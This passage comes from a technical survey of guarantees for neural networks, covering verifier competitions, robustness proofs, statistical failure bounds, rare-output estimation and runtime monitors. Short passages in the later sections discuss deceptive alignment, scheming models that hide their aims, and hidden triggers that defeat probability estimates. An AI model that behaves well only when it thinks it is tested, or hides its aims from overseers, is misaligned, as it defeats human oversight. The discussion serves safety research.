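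Some of the choices make the tools look worse, though. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, the designers removed images that simple linear bounds are enough to prove. So the 61.5% with a proof (123 out of 200) is a share of the images that were neither easy to prove nor easy to attack, not of all images.

The table also suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property and failed to prove 77 of the transformer ones. Some of the VGG-16 properties change only a single pixel, and a small change to the input leaves most ReLUs firmly on or off, so the verifier has few ReLUs to split into separate cases. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, multiplies its internal values together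 and passes them through functions that are harder to bound with straight lines. The transformers tested had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. If the proofs are correct, this would be a big advance, but the benchmark is badly suited to catching false proofs because its designers removed most images with a known counterexample. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

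The competition also has no general way to check proofs. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that claims a proof gives only its verdict, which stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by using problems whose answers the designers already know. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, received eight penalties on one of them. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, but until then users have to trust the whole verifier.

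This matters more now that AI systems write verifiers. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 instances with no penalties, but stronger evidence of its soundness than a lack of penalties would be good to have.

### What local robustness implies for safety

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust around an image if it gives the same label to every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale.

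The CIFAR-10 dataset contains small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, a single photograph has about 10^1465 variants, and a proof of local robustness covers all of them.

But nobody could tell these variants apart by eye. If the whole photograph becomes two steps brighter, it falls outside the guarantee. The NSF workshop report *Science of Safe AI* calls such threat models narrow and artificial, since real cameras have to deal with rain, fog and people altering the scene. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one photograph. Someone would have to prove the property again for each new photograph, and a car's camera produces dozens every second.

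A robust network can also be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust, because its output never changes. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, proving it robust around that image shows only that it will make the same mistake on nearby images. The best label may also change within the neighbourhood, in which case the network should not be robust there.

Robustness proofs are most useful where engineers have an independent reason to care about a particular neighbourhood of inputs. Suppose the battery's thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C. A proof that an error of this size changes the charging order by at most 0.1 megawatts is a useful premise in an argument about the whole installation. The power-flow benchmark comes closer to this than the image benchmarks. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the properties limit how far the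 predictions can violate the grid's constraints on voltage, generation and line capacity when demand varies around a known profile. The benchmark's designers say that their variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws, so these proofs aren't ready for use in a control room either.

Developers can make robustness easier to prove by training for it, usually by adding a penalty for wide bounds, but this lowers ordinary accuracy. The networks in Kaulen's benchmark were trained this way with state-of-the-art methods. At ε = 2/255, the best of them provably classified 66% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under every allowed change, and its ordinary accuracy was 84%. At ε = 8/255, the best provable accuracy was 35% and the best ordinary accuracy was 58%, from different networks. Conventional networks exceed 95% on the same images, and few developers would give up that much accuracy to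 guard against changes too small to see.

### Compact proofs from interpretability

Branch-and-bound treats a network as a collection of ReLUs and doesn't require any understanding of how the network works. Such an understanding might let us prove more with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can understand.

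"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained on Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K input numbers. Such a bound might state that a network is right on at least 90% of inputs. Accuracy here is an average over all possible inputs, unlike the worst-case properties in VNN-COMP.

With four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them and counting the right answers is a valid proof of its exact accuracy, but for ten numbers this would take more than 10^18 runs.

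A shorter proof uses the algorithm the network has learned. Roughly, the network attends more to larger numbers and outputs the number it attends to most. In simplified form, the proof checks each pair of numbers to see whether the larger one attracts enough extra attention to outweigh several copies of the smaller. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs. If the check succeeds for 40 and 20, for example, it covers every input in which 40 is the largest number and the rest are 20s, without running the network on any of them. If it fails for 63 and 62, the proof has to count every input that depends on this pair as a possible mistake, even though the network may get most of them right. The bound on accuracy is then lower than the true accuracy.

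Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies by proof length, measured as the computation needed to check the proof, and by how close the bound came to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and seemed to require more understanding of the network. Bounds were tighter when that understanding was more faithful to what the network does. This suggests that proofs could also be used to test explanations of a network, a use that has little to do with safety. An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong or incomplete, and trying to derive a bound from it is a test that such an explanation is unlikely to pass.

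The main obstacle was the unexplained part of the network. Suppose a simple pattern accounts for most of a network's attention scores and leaves 64 small contributions, each of size 0.1 and apparently random in sign. Their sum will typically be around 0.8, because most of them cancel. Without checking that they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case, a sum of 6.4. If the right answer leads by 3, the network is almost always correct, but the proof fails because 6.4 is larger than 3. When several matrices with unexplained parts like this are multiplied together, the worst-case allowances multiply too. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors. Assuming that the unexplained parts behave like random noise would avoid the problem, but it would produce a heuristic estimate instead of a proof.

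Later work has continued to study small networks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross, studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Their proof ran three times faster than testing every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. When they tried to build proofs from two earlier explanations of the same kind of network, they got only vacuous bounds, which is some evidence that those explanations had missed something.

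A threefold saving on 14,400 inputs is not much. Researchers hope the saving will grow with the size of the problem, as it does in Max-of-K when K increases. But this depends on understanding large networks almost completely, because whatever remains unexplained goes into the error term at its worst-case value. Nobody has an explanation anywhere near that complete for a model with billions of parameters.

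### Language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a less ambitious goal but works with larger models. Researchers often study a model's internals on a single input, and the paper's method tries to extend what they find to all inputs within a small distance of that one. The paper applies the same technique to outputs, including those of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

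A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method tries to certify that GPT-2's prediction of the next token stays the same if these numbers shift by no more than ε. At ε = 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. Each certificate covers the prediction of only one token, while a chatbot's answer may have hundreds. Swapping one word in the prompt for another generally moves the embedding much further than 0.002, so the certificate generally doesn't cover such changes. It also doesn't show that the predicted token is true or harmless.

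Even this modest result isn't a sound bound. The method widens its estimates by a safety multiplier chosen by experiment, which a proof wouldn't need. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of the GPT-2 samples, but random sampling and attacks showed that some of the certificates were false. With a multiplier of 2, the same tests found no false ones in 450 checks across GPT-2 and a much smaller model. At ε = 0.002, however, there were only twenty GPT-2 certificates to test, and failing to break them is only the kind of evidence that ordinary testing gives.

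In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for research into the safety of general-purpose AI. The resulting paper, *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the current science of building trustworthy AI doesn't fully cover all risks. Its definition of verification is correspondingly loose, and includes giving qualitative reasons to think that a system meets its specification. A developer can therefore verify a frontier model in this sense without proving anything.

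Progress in formal verification since then gives little reason to revise that judgement. Dolcetti and colleagues contrast competition networks of up to a few million parameters with language models that have hundreds of billions. They overlook VGG-16, which is larger but still about a thousand times smaller than those language models, and the proofs about it concern changes to pixels. The same proofs scaled up to a frontier model would show that its next token is stable under tiny changes to its embeddings, which is not what people worry about.

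Verifiers can do more for the small networks around a language model than for the model itself. One proposal, from the safeNLP benchmark, is to use verified classifiers to screen what users type before it reaches the larger model. These classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the benchmark defines the smallest box containing the embeddings of the question and of variants with typing errors and different wording. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

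These networks have only 4,000 parameters, which is small enough to verify, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting the other 61%. Some of the refutations may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence that a person could type. The proofs start from the embedding, which a separate, unverified language model produces. If a user finds a wording whose embedding lands outside the box, the proof doesn't apply.

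## Guarantees stated as probabilities

Anyone who can run a large language model can count how often it fails and use statistics to turn those counts into a bound on its probability of failure. This works even though nobody can prove a useful bound on everything the model might output, because the calculation is the same for a model of any size. The bound's meaning depends on what the tester sampled and how.

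### What the probability ranges over

Suppose a certificate for the battery's controller puts the probability of overheating at one in ten thousand. This might describe the inputs, meaning that the battery overheats on one day in ten thousand if weather and demand vary as they did in the past. It might instead describe the verifier's random sampling, meaning that the verifier had a one in ten thousand chance of drawing cases that didn't reveal the problem and approving a controller that overheats the battery every summer. Or it might describe uncertainty about the world, meaning that the engineers are 99.99% sure that the battery heats by at most 2 °C a minute, and if they are wrong it may overheat every day.

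These claims have different consequences. If the figure is the chance that a battery overheats on a given day, an operator with a thousand such batteries should expect one to overheat about every ten days. If it is the chance that the verifier was wrong through bad luck, or that the engineers misjudged the heating rate, most likely no battery will ever overheat, but there is a small chance that they all will.

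Language models add another source of randomness, because they usually pick each token at random from a list of likely ones. The same prompt can get a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. A failure rate of 0.1% might therefore be an average over prompts, over answers to a single prompt, or over both.

### The zero-failure bound

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, and each test is drawn independently from the conditions in which people will use it, then for large *n* its failure probability is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. A system with failure probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing every test. This chance is smaller than 5% when *p* is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), so the tester can rule out those values of *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes this limit about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

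Three thousand passes therefore give a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but an AI agent can take a thousand steps to complete one task. If each step independently fails 0.1% of the time and any failure ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Passes without a failure | Bound on failure per step (95% confidence) | Chance that a 1,000-step task fails at that rate |
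|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the tests don't show that it is. A tester can also run whole tasks instead of single steps. Passing 300 complete tasks bounds the failure rate per task at 1%. That takes 300,000 steps, as many as the last row of the table, but the tester no longer has to assume that steps fail independently.

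In the 3,000-pass example, 0.1% is the limit on the system's failure rate, and 95% is the test's minimum chance of rejecting a system that exceeds that limit. The chance that a system that passes is within the limit can be much lower than 95%. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 systems, of which 990 fail slightly more than 0.1% of the time and ten never fail. About fifty of the 990 pass by luck, along with the ten that never fail, so about five out of six systems that pass exceed the limit.

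The developer can guard against this by dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the candidates. With *L* candidates and a total permitted error of δ, showing that a candidate's failure probability is below *p* takes more than log(*L*/δ)/−log(1 − *p*) passes. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same formula. For *p* = 0.1%, a single candidate needs 2,995 passes, while each of 1,000 candidates needs about 9,900. The number of passes per candidate grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

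### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Lowering the bound on failure probability by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests. Civil airliners are supposed to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is not unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. But by the 3/*n* rule, showing at 95% confidence that the requirement is met would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

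Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation of the probability that the system will keep working. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least *t* more failure-free hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible at the start. The probability of surviving *t*₀ hours is e^(−λ*t*₀), so each hour without a failure makes lower rates more plausible. Averaging the probability of surviving *t* more hours over the updated distribution of λ gives the formula.

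When *t* equals *t*₀, the formula gives one half, so a system that has run perfectly for a thousand hours has an even chance of failing within the next thousand. An observer with other evidence can start with a more favourable belief, but the test then contributes little. To conclude after a thousand-hour test that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test.

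In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) at NASA considered a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

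The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to restart the count after each fix. The same applies to AI developers who retrain a model whenever it fails a test.

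Another idea is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each version errs once in a million runs, independently of the others, then two err together in about three of every 10^12 runs. At one run per second, Butler and Finelli calculate, the system fails with a probability of about 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, that probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. To confirm independence by testing, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which is as rare as the system failure itself. Several AI detectors monitoring the same model have the same weakness if they tend to miss the same things.

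Some later writers took these arguments to show that testing can never support a claim better than 10^-4 or 10^-5. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set any such limit. What testing can show depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the test oracle, which decides if each run passed, can be trusted. An oracle that overlooks one kind of failure will miss it even in a billion runs. Language models are also cheap to run in bulk, and developers often use another language model as the oracle.

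Testers can sometimes make stronger claims by combining tests with other evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the few prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the design meets its target. They then assume the worst case consistent with those beliefs. This gives some credit for good design and verification without unjustified optimism. According to the paper, this won't be enough for ultra-high reliability, but it can help with less extreme targets.

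### Randomized smoothing

Statistical bounds are best justified when the verifier supplies the randomness. Randomized smoothing uses this to certify image classifiers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed its standard form in 2019. It only requires running the classifier, so it applies to classifiers of any size.

The procedure adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in the image, classifies the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. A new, smoothed classifier outputs the most common label. If the original classifier labels a share *q* of all possible noisy copies "cat", and *q* is more than half, then the smoothed classifier labels every image within a distance R = σΦ⁻¹(*q*) of this one "cat". Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes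 in pixel values.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how far the "cat" share can fall. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the "cat" copies from the rest, and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. A change of size *r* then lowers the share from *q* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) − *r*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than R.

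If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and *q* is 99%, the radius is 0.58. For a small CIFAR-10 photograph, the guarantee then covers an attacker who changes one of the 3,072 numbers by 0.58, or all of them by between two and three of the usual 255 brightness steps.

*q* is unknown, so the verifier has to bound it by sampling. Suppose it classifies 100,000 noisy copies and every answer is "cat". For 99.9% confidence, the zero-failure bound uses 6.9 in place of 3, so *q* is above 99.993% and the radius is 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 2.5σ.

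The probability in this guarantee comes only from the verifier's noise. The samples are independent because the verifier's own random number generator produces them, and the guarantee doesn't depend on where the image came from. An attacker who chooses the image and knows everything about the classifier gains no advantage within the radius. The certificate is wrong only if the verifier drew an unlucky set of noise samples, which has at most a 0.1% chance.

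The certificate requires running the classifier many times per image, and the added noise lowers accuracy by hiding detail. It covers only the smoothed classifier, so the operator has to use that one. Like any proof of local robustness, it doesn't show that the label is right.

### Conformal prediction

When inputs come from the outside world, the verifier has to make assumptions about them. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others began developing in the late 1990s, requires fairly weak ones. It turns any predictor's output into a range, or a set of labels, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

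Suppose a model forecasts the battery's peak temperature each day, and the operator wants a range that contains the actual peak at least 90% of the time. The operator takes 99 past days that the model didn't train on, records how far off each forecast was, and sorts the errors. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 °C, tomorrow's range is the forecast plus or minus 1.5 °C. In general, for *n* past days and a permitted error rate α, the operator uses the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

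The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 past days and tomorrow could have come in any order with equal probability. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The 90% guarantee holds even if the forecasts are poor, though the range is then wider.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all days. If 5% of days are very hot, the range could be right on only 52% of those days and 92% of the other days, even though the battery is most likely to overheat on very hot days. Conformal prediction is also no better than ordinary testing for guaranteeing very high reliability. A 99.99% guarantee requires at least 9,999 past days, or about 27 years of records. With fewer, the method can only return an unlimited range.

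### Certifying language models by sampling

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses similar statistics to certify language models. It presents a programming language for describing random prompts. A Lumos program draws independent prompts, sends them to a model and counts the acceptable responses. It can then compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of failure, which excludes every value that would make the observed count too unlikely. This extends the zero-failure calculation to any number of failures.

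For example, a Lumos program can describe conversations using a graph of questions that seek harmful information, with links between questions of similar meaning. A random path through the graph forms a conversation in which each question leads naturally to the next. The certificate bounds the probability that such a conversation gets at least one harmful response.

The main results are certified lower bounds on the probability of failure. The vision-language model Qwen-VL had at least a 90% chance of responding incorrectly or unsafely to driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution of prompts, at 95% confidence. For the privacy result, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled prompts and used a deterministic verifier to cover the model's possible answers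 to each one.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that black-box statistical certification provides the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments. That may be true of large proprietary models, but the guarantee applies only to the prompt distribution someone chose. This limitation matters less when the result is bad. A model that leaks private information on 24% of the prompts in some distribution has a privacy problem if an attacker could send such prompts. A failure rate below 0.1% on the same distribution would be reassuring only if the prompts resembled what users and attackers send.

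*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. It uses a two-sided 95% interval, so after *n* harmless answers the upper bound is about 3.7/*n*, instead of the 3/*n* that a one-sided bound would give. Each experiment was limited to 1,000 generated tokens. For one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, this allowed about a dozen answers. None were harmful, and the upper bound was 26%.

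The paper's main contribution is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, computed without random sampling. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. The algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. It may miss some but never counts one twice, so the total cannot exceed the true probability. The search can use guesses about the model's internals, and the bound holds even if those guesses are wrong.

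For one prompt to a small Llama model, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was 0.00006% and the upper bound from sampling was 4.9%, about 80,000 times higher. The experiment counted an answer as harmful if it contained a phrase from a short list. The lower bound proves that the model can produce such an answer, but it cannot show that the model is safe. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, a tester would need 3.7 million harmless answers to this one prompt.

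In another approach, the model answers a question only when it reports enough confidence, and otherwise passes it to someone else. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson bounds to set the confidence threshold. With a 20% limit on the error rate, the procedure let a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 99.8% of a set of school science questions, and its actual error rate was 8.1%. The same model could answer 43.6% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a 10% limit, the procedure certified no model on either set. The 8.1% error rate on the science questions was below that limit, but the sample was apparently too small to prove it.

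Guarantees for each turn weaken over a long conversation, as they do over the thousand-step task. If a certificate guarantees a safe response with a probability of at least 99% on each turn, multiplying gives only 60.5% for fifty turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by sorting the states of a conversation into groups, with separate bounds for what happens within a group and when the conversation moves between groups. In experiments on six models, observed safety was higher than the certified bounds. This is consistent with the bounds being valid but doesn't prove it, because some invalid bounds would also be lower than the observed safety.

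### Distribution shift and adversaries

All these bounds on inputs assume that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose 0.1% of test inputs cause a failure, but the two distributions differ. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most 1%. Without such a limit, the probability could be 100%, because users might send only the inputs that fail.

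The deferral experiment shows how large the effect can be. Its confidence thresholds were meant to keep errors below 20% on the science questions. With the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, without recalibration, all five models exceeded that limit. A Llama model was wrong on 49.6% of the questions it answered instead of deferring, and a small Gemma model on 50.6%. Both sets consist of ordinary written questions, and nobody was trying to fool the models.

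A probabilistic guarantee is weaker against an adversary, who searches for inputs that fail. A test with random prompts may show that failures are rare, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 0.1% of the time, someone who sends it 3,000 times, as many attempts as the tester needed to establish the 0.1% bound, has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

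The model might also behave differently in tests than in real use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for signs that it is still in training and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet in use. If the model would do something catastrophic on any of those inputs, the probability of catastrophe on the wide distribution is above zero. But it could easily be one in a billion, far too low to find by sampling.

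### Heuristic arguments

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's structure. Its approach comes from the 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which co-author Mark Xu discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). The approach uses heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless there is a known reason not to. Mathematicians often reason this way about statements they can't prove.

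Goldbach's conjecture is an example. About one in every ln N numbers near N is prime. An even number N can be split into two positive whole numbers in about N/2 ways. If the two parts are prime independently, about N/(2(ln N)²) of these splits should consist of two primes. For N = 4 × 10^18, that is about 10^15 splits, so finding none would be astonishing.

The estimate can change when someone notices a connection between the two parts. For example, if N is even, its two parts are either both even or both odd, and 2 is the only even prime. Accounting for this doubles the estimate. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument is open to revision when someone notices something new, and it could in principle turn out to be badly wrong.

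Compact proofs about neural networks give loose bounds because they allow for the worst case in every unexplained part of the network. Heuristic arguments avoid this by presuming that the unexplained parts are independent, so that most of their effects cancel. The resulting estimate is usually much closer to the truth than a proven bound, but it is wrong if those effects all add up on some dangerous input.

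### Experiments on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens that the model output on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 prompts. They estimated these probabilities by running each model on about four billion prompts, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them. With so few runs, ordinary sampling usually doesn't produce a given token even once.

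Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if the output appears on one in ten of the new prompts, and each of those prompts is ten million times less common in the original distribution, the estimate is one in 100 million. The estimate is right on average, but it can be far too low, or even zero, if the sample misses prompts that produce the output.

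The other methods don't need to find any prompt that triggers the output. The better of these methods splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and assumes they are independent. It can therefore combine the first part from any prompt with the second part from any other. This turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token.

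Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the splitting method. A simpler method that fits a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The Center is still interested in methods that don't search, because some rare behaviour may be practically impossible to find. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of how likely that hash is.

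The experiments are a long way from estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Each prompt consisted of independently chosen tokens, and the behaviour was a single output token, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton point out that the behaviour people worry about would involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new estimator for the same range of probabilities. The estimator splits a rare event into a series of more common stages, each of which brings the model closer to the target output. If the model has a one in ten chance of reaching each of eight stages once it has reached the previous one, the whole event has a probability of one in 100 million, but each stage is common enough to sample.

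The Alignment Research Center turned to simpler networks. *Competing with sampling* describes how the Center reorganised its research in 2025 around the goal of outperforming random sampling. The guiding idea is the matching sampling principle, which holds that anything that can be estimated by random sampling can be estimated at least as well by a method that works from the network's structure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a conjecture.

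The best evidence for this approach so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of simple layered networks with random, untrained weights, without running the networks on any input. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network, whereas interval bound propagation passes a range for each neuron. Their method starts with averages and correlations and adds finer corrections when the user wants more accuracy.

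For wide enough networks of a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the width of the network. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

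The theorem bounds the error only on average over randomly chosen weights. The error could be large for any particular network, and trained weights are not random. Suppose a trained model misbehaves exactly when two internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 10,000. If the features are independent, the model misbehaves on one input in 100 million, but if both respond to the same hidden trigger, it misbehaves on one in 10,000. Someone who knew about the trigger could correct an estimate that assumed independence, but the method doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

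Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training can lower the estimate by making the model safer or by producing a model for which the estimate is wrong. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate even when the model is trained to lower its estimate, and nobody has yet built one for a trained language model.

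*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes another objection, about scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them. An explanation of such a model has to include the scheming, even though the scheming doesn't affect training performance. It must also leave out countless other details that don't affect performance, and it isn't clear how to distinguish those details from the scheming. In a comment on it, someone who had returned to the Center wrote that the Center had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

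## Guaranteeing recovery instead of perfect behaviour

An operator who can always bring a system back to safety in time doesn't need to know how often the AI in charge of it will misbehave. Guaranteeing recovery is therefore attractive when the AI is too complicated to analyse. But recovery can mean several things, and a system that recovers in one sense may still be unsafe in another.

### Definitions of recovery

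*Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974) gave an early definition of self-stabilisation for networks in which each machine can observe only its neighbours. The designer chooses which states of the whole network count as legitimate. The network is self-stabilising if it always reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of moves from any starting state, and every move from a legitimate state leads to another.

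Dijkstra's first example is a ring of machines that take turns to act. In a ring of three, each machine stores a number from 0 to 2. The first machine may act when its number equals the last machine's, and it acts by adding one to its own number, with 2 going back to 0. Each of the other machines may act when its number differs from the previous machine's, and it acts by copying the previous machine's number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may act.

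Suppose a fault leaves the three machines storing 0, 1 and 0, so that all of them may act. After any one of them acts, exactly one machine may act next, and from then on the turn passes around the ring. No machine has to detect the fault or look at the whole ring. Dijkstra heard that two computers with shared resources began using this method within weeks of its discovery.

This guarantee covers any starting state, whatever fault produced it. But recovery could take a million moves and still count as finite, and the definition doesn't limit what happens in the meantime. The guarantee also assumes that faults corrupt the stored numbers and not the programs, and that no new faults occur before the network settles. A battery on the electricity grid can't be self-stabilising if it can burn, because no sequence of moves leads from a burnt battery to a working one.

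Physical systems usually need a deadline for recovery. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define resilience using two times, α and β. After a system violates a requirement φ, it must meet φ again within time α and then keep meeting it for at least time β. They write this in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time:

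¬φ **U**[0,α] **G**[0,β) φ

In words, φ is false until some moment within time α, and from that moment φ is true for at least time β.

Suppose the battery lasts longer if it stays below 45 °C, but short periods above that do little harm. The operator might require it to recover within α = 10 minutes and then stay below 45 °C for at least β = 60 minutes. If the battery recovers in 7 minutes and stays below the limit for 90, it has a margin of 3 minutes on recovery time and 30 on duration. Chen and colleagues keep these two margins separate because they don't want to assume that a faster recovery is worth more than a longer-lasting one. In *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), they look for control strategies that do well on both.

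The formula counts only the first return. Suppose a self-driving car leaves its lane, returns for a second, drifts out again and then stays in the lane for good. It could satisfy an ordinary stability requirement, which accepts any lasting return before the deadline, but it fails this formula. To cover repeated departures, Chen and colleagues suggest requiring the formula at every moment. That seems too strict, because the formula fails just before any new departure, when the car is in its lane but won't stay there for time β. Requiring the formula only when the car is out of its lane would express what they want.

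*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses "resilience" differently, to mean the largest disturbance under which a system still meets its specification. If the battery starts at 40 °C and heats by 2 °C a minute, it can charge for five minutes without passing 60 °C as long as the disturbance adds no more than another 2 °C a minute. A system can tolerate large disturbances and still be unable to recover from one that exceeds its limit.

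These definitions don't quite fit a hard limit like 60 °C, which the battery must never exceed, even briefly. Recovery has to begin before that happens, so the operator needs proof that the battery is always in a state from which a backup can still keep it within the limit.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture provides this kind of guarantee. An advanced controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks the system's state and hands control to a simple backup controller when necessary. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup, but not the advanced controller.

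The monitor has to keep the system in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe. Checking only that the next state is safe isn't enough. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the monitor detects an upcoming violation, it may be too late to prevent it.

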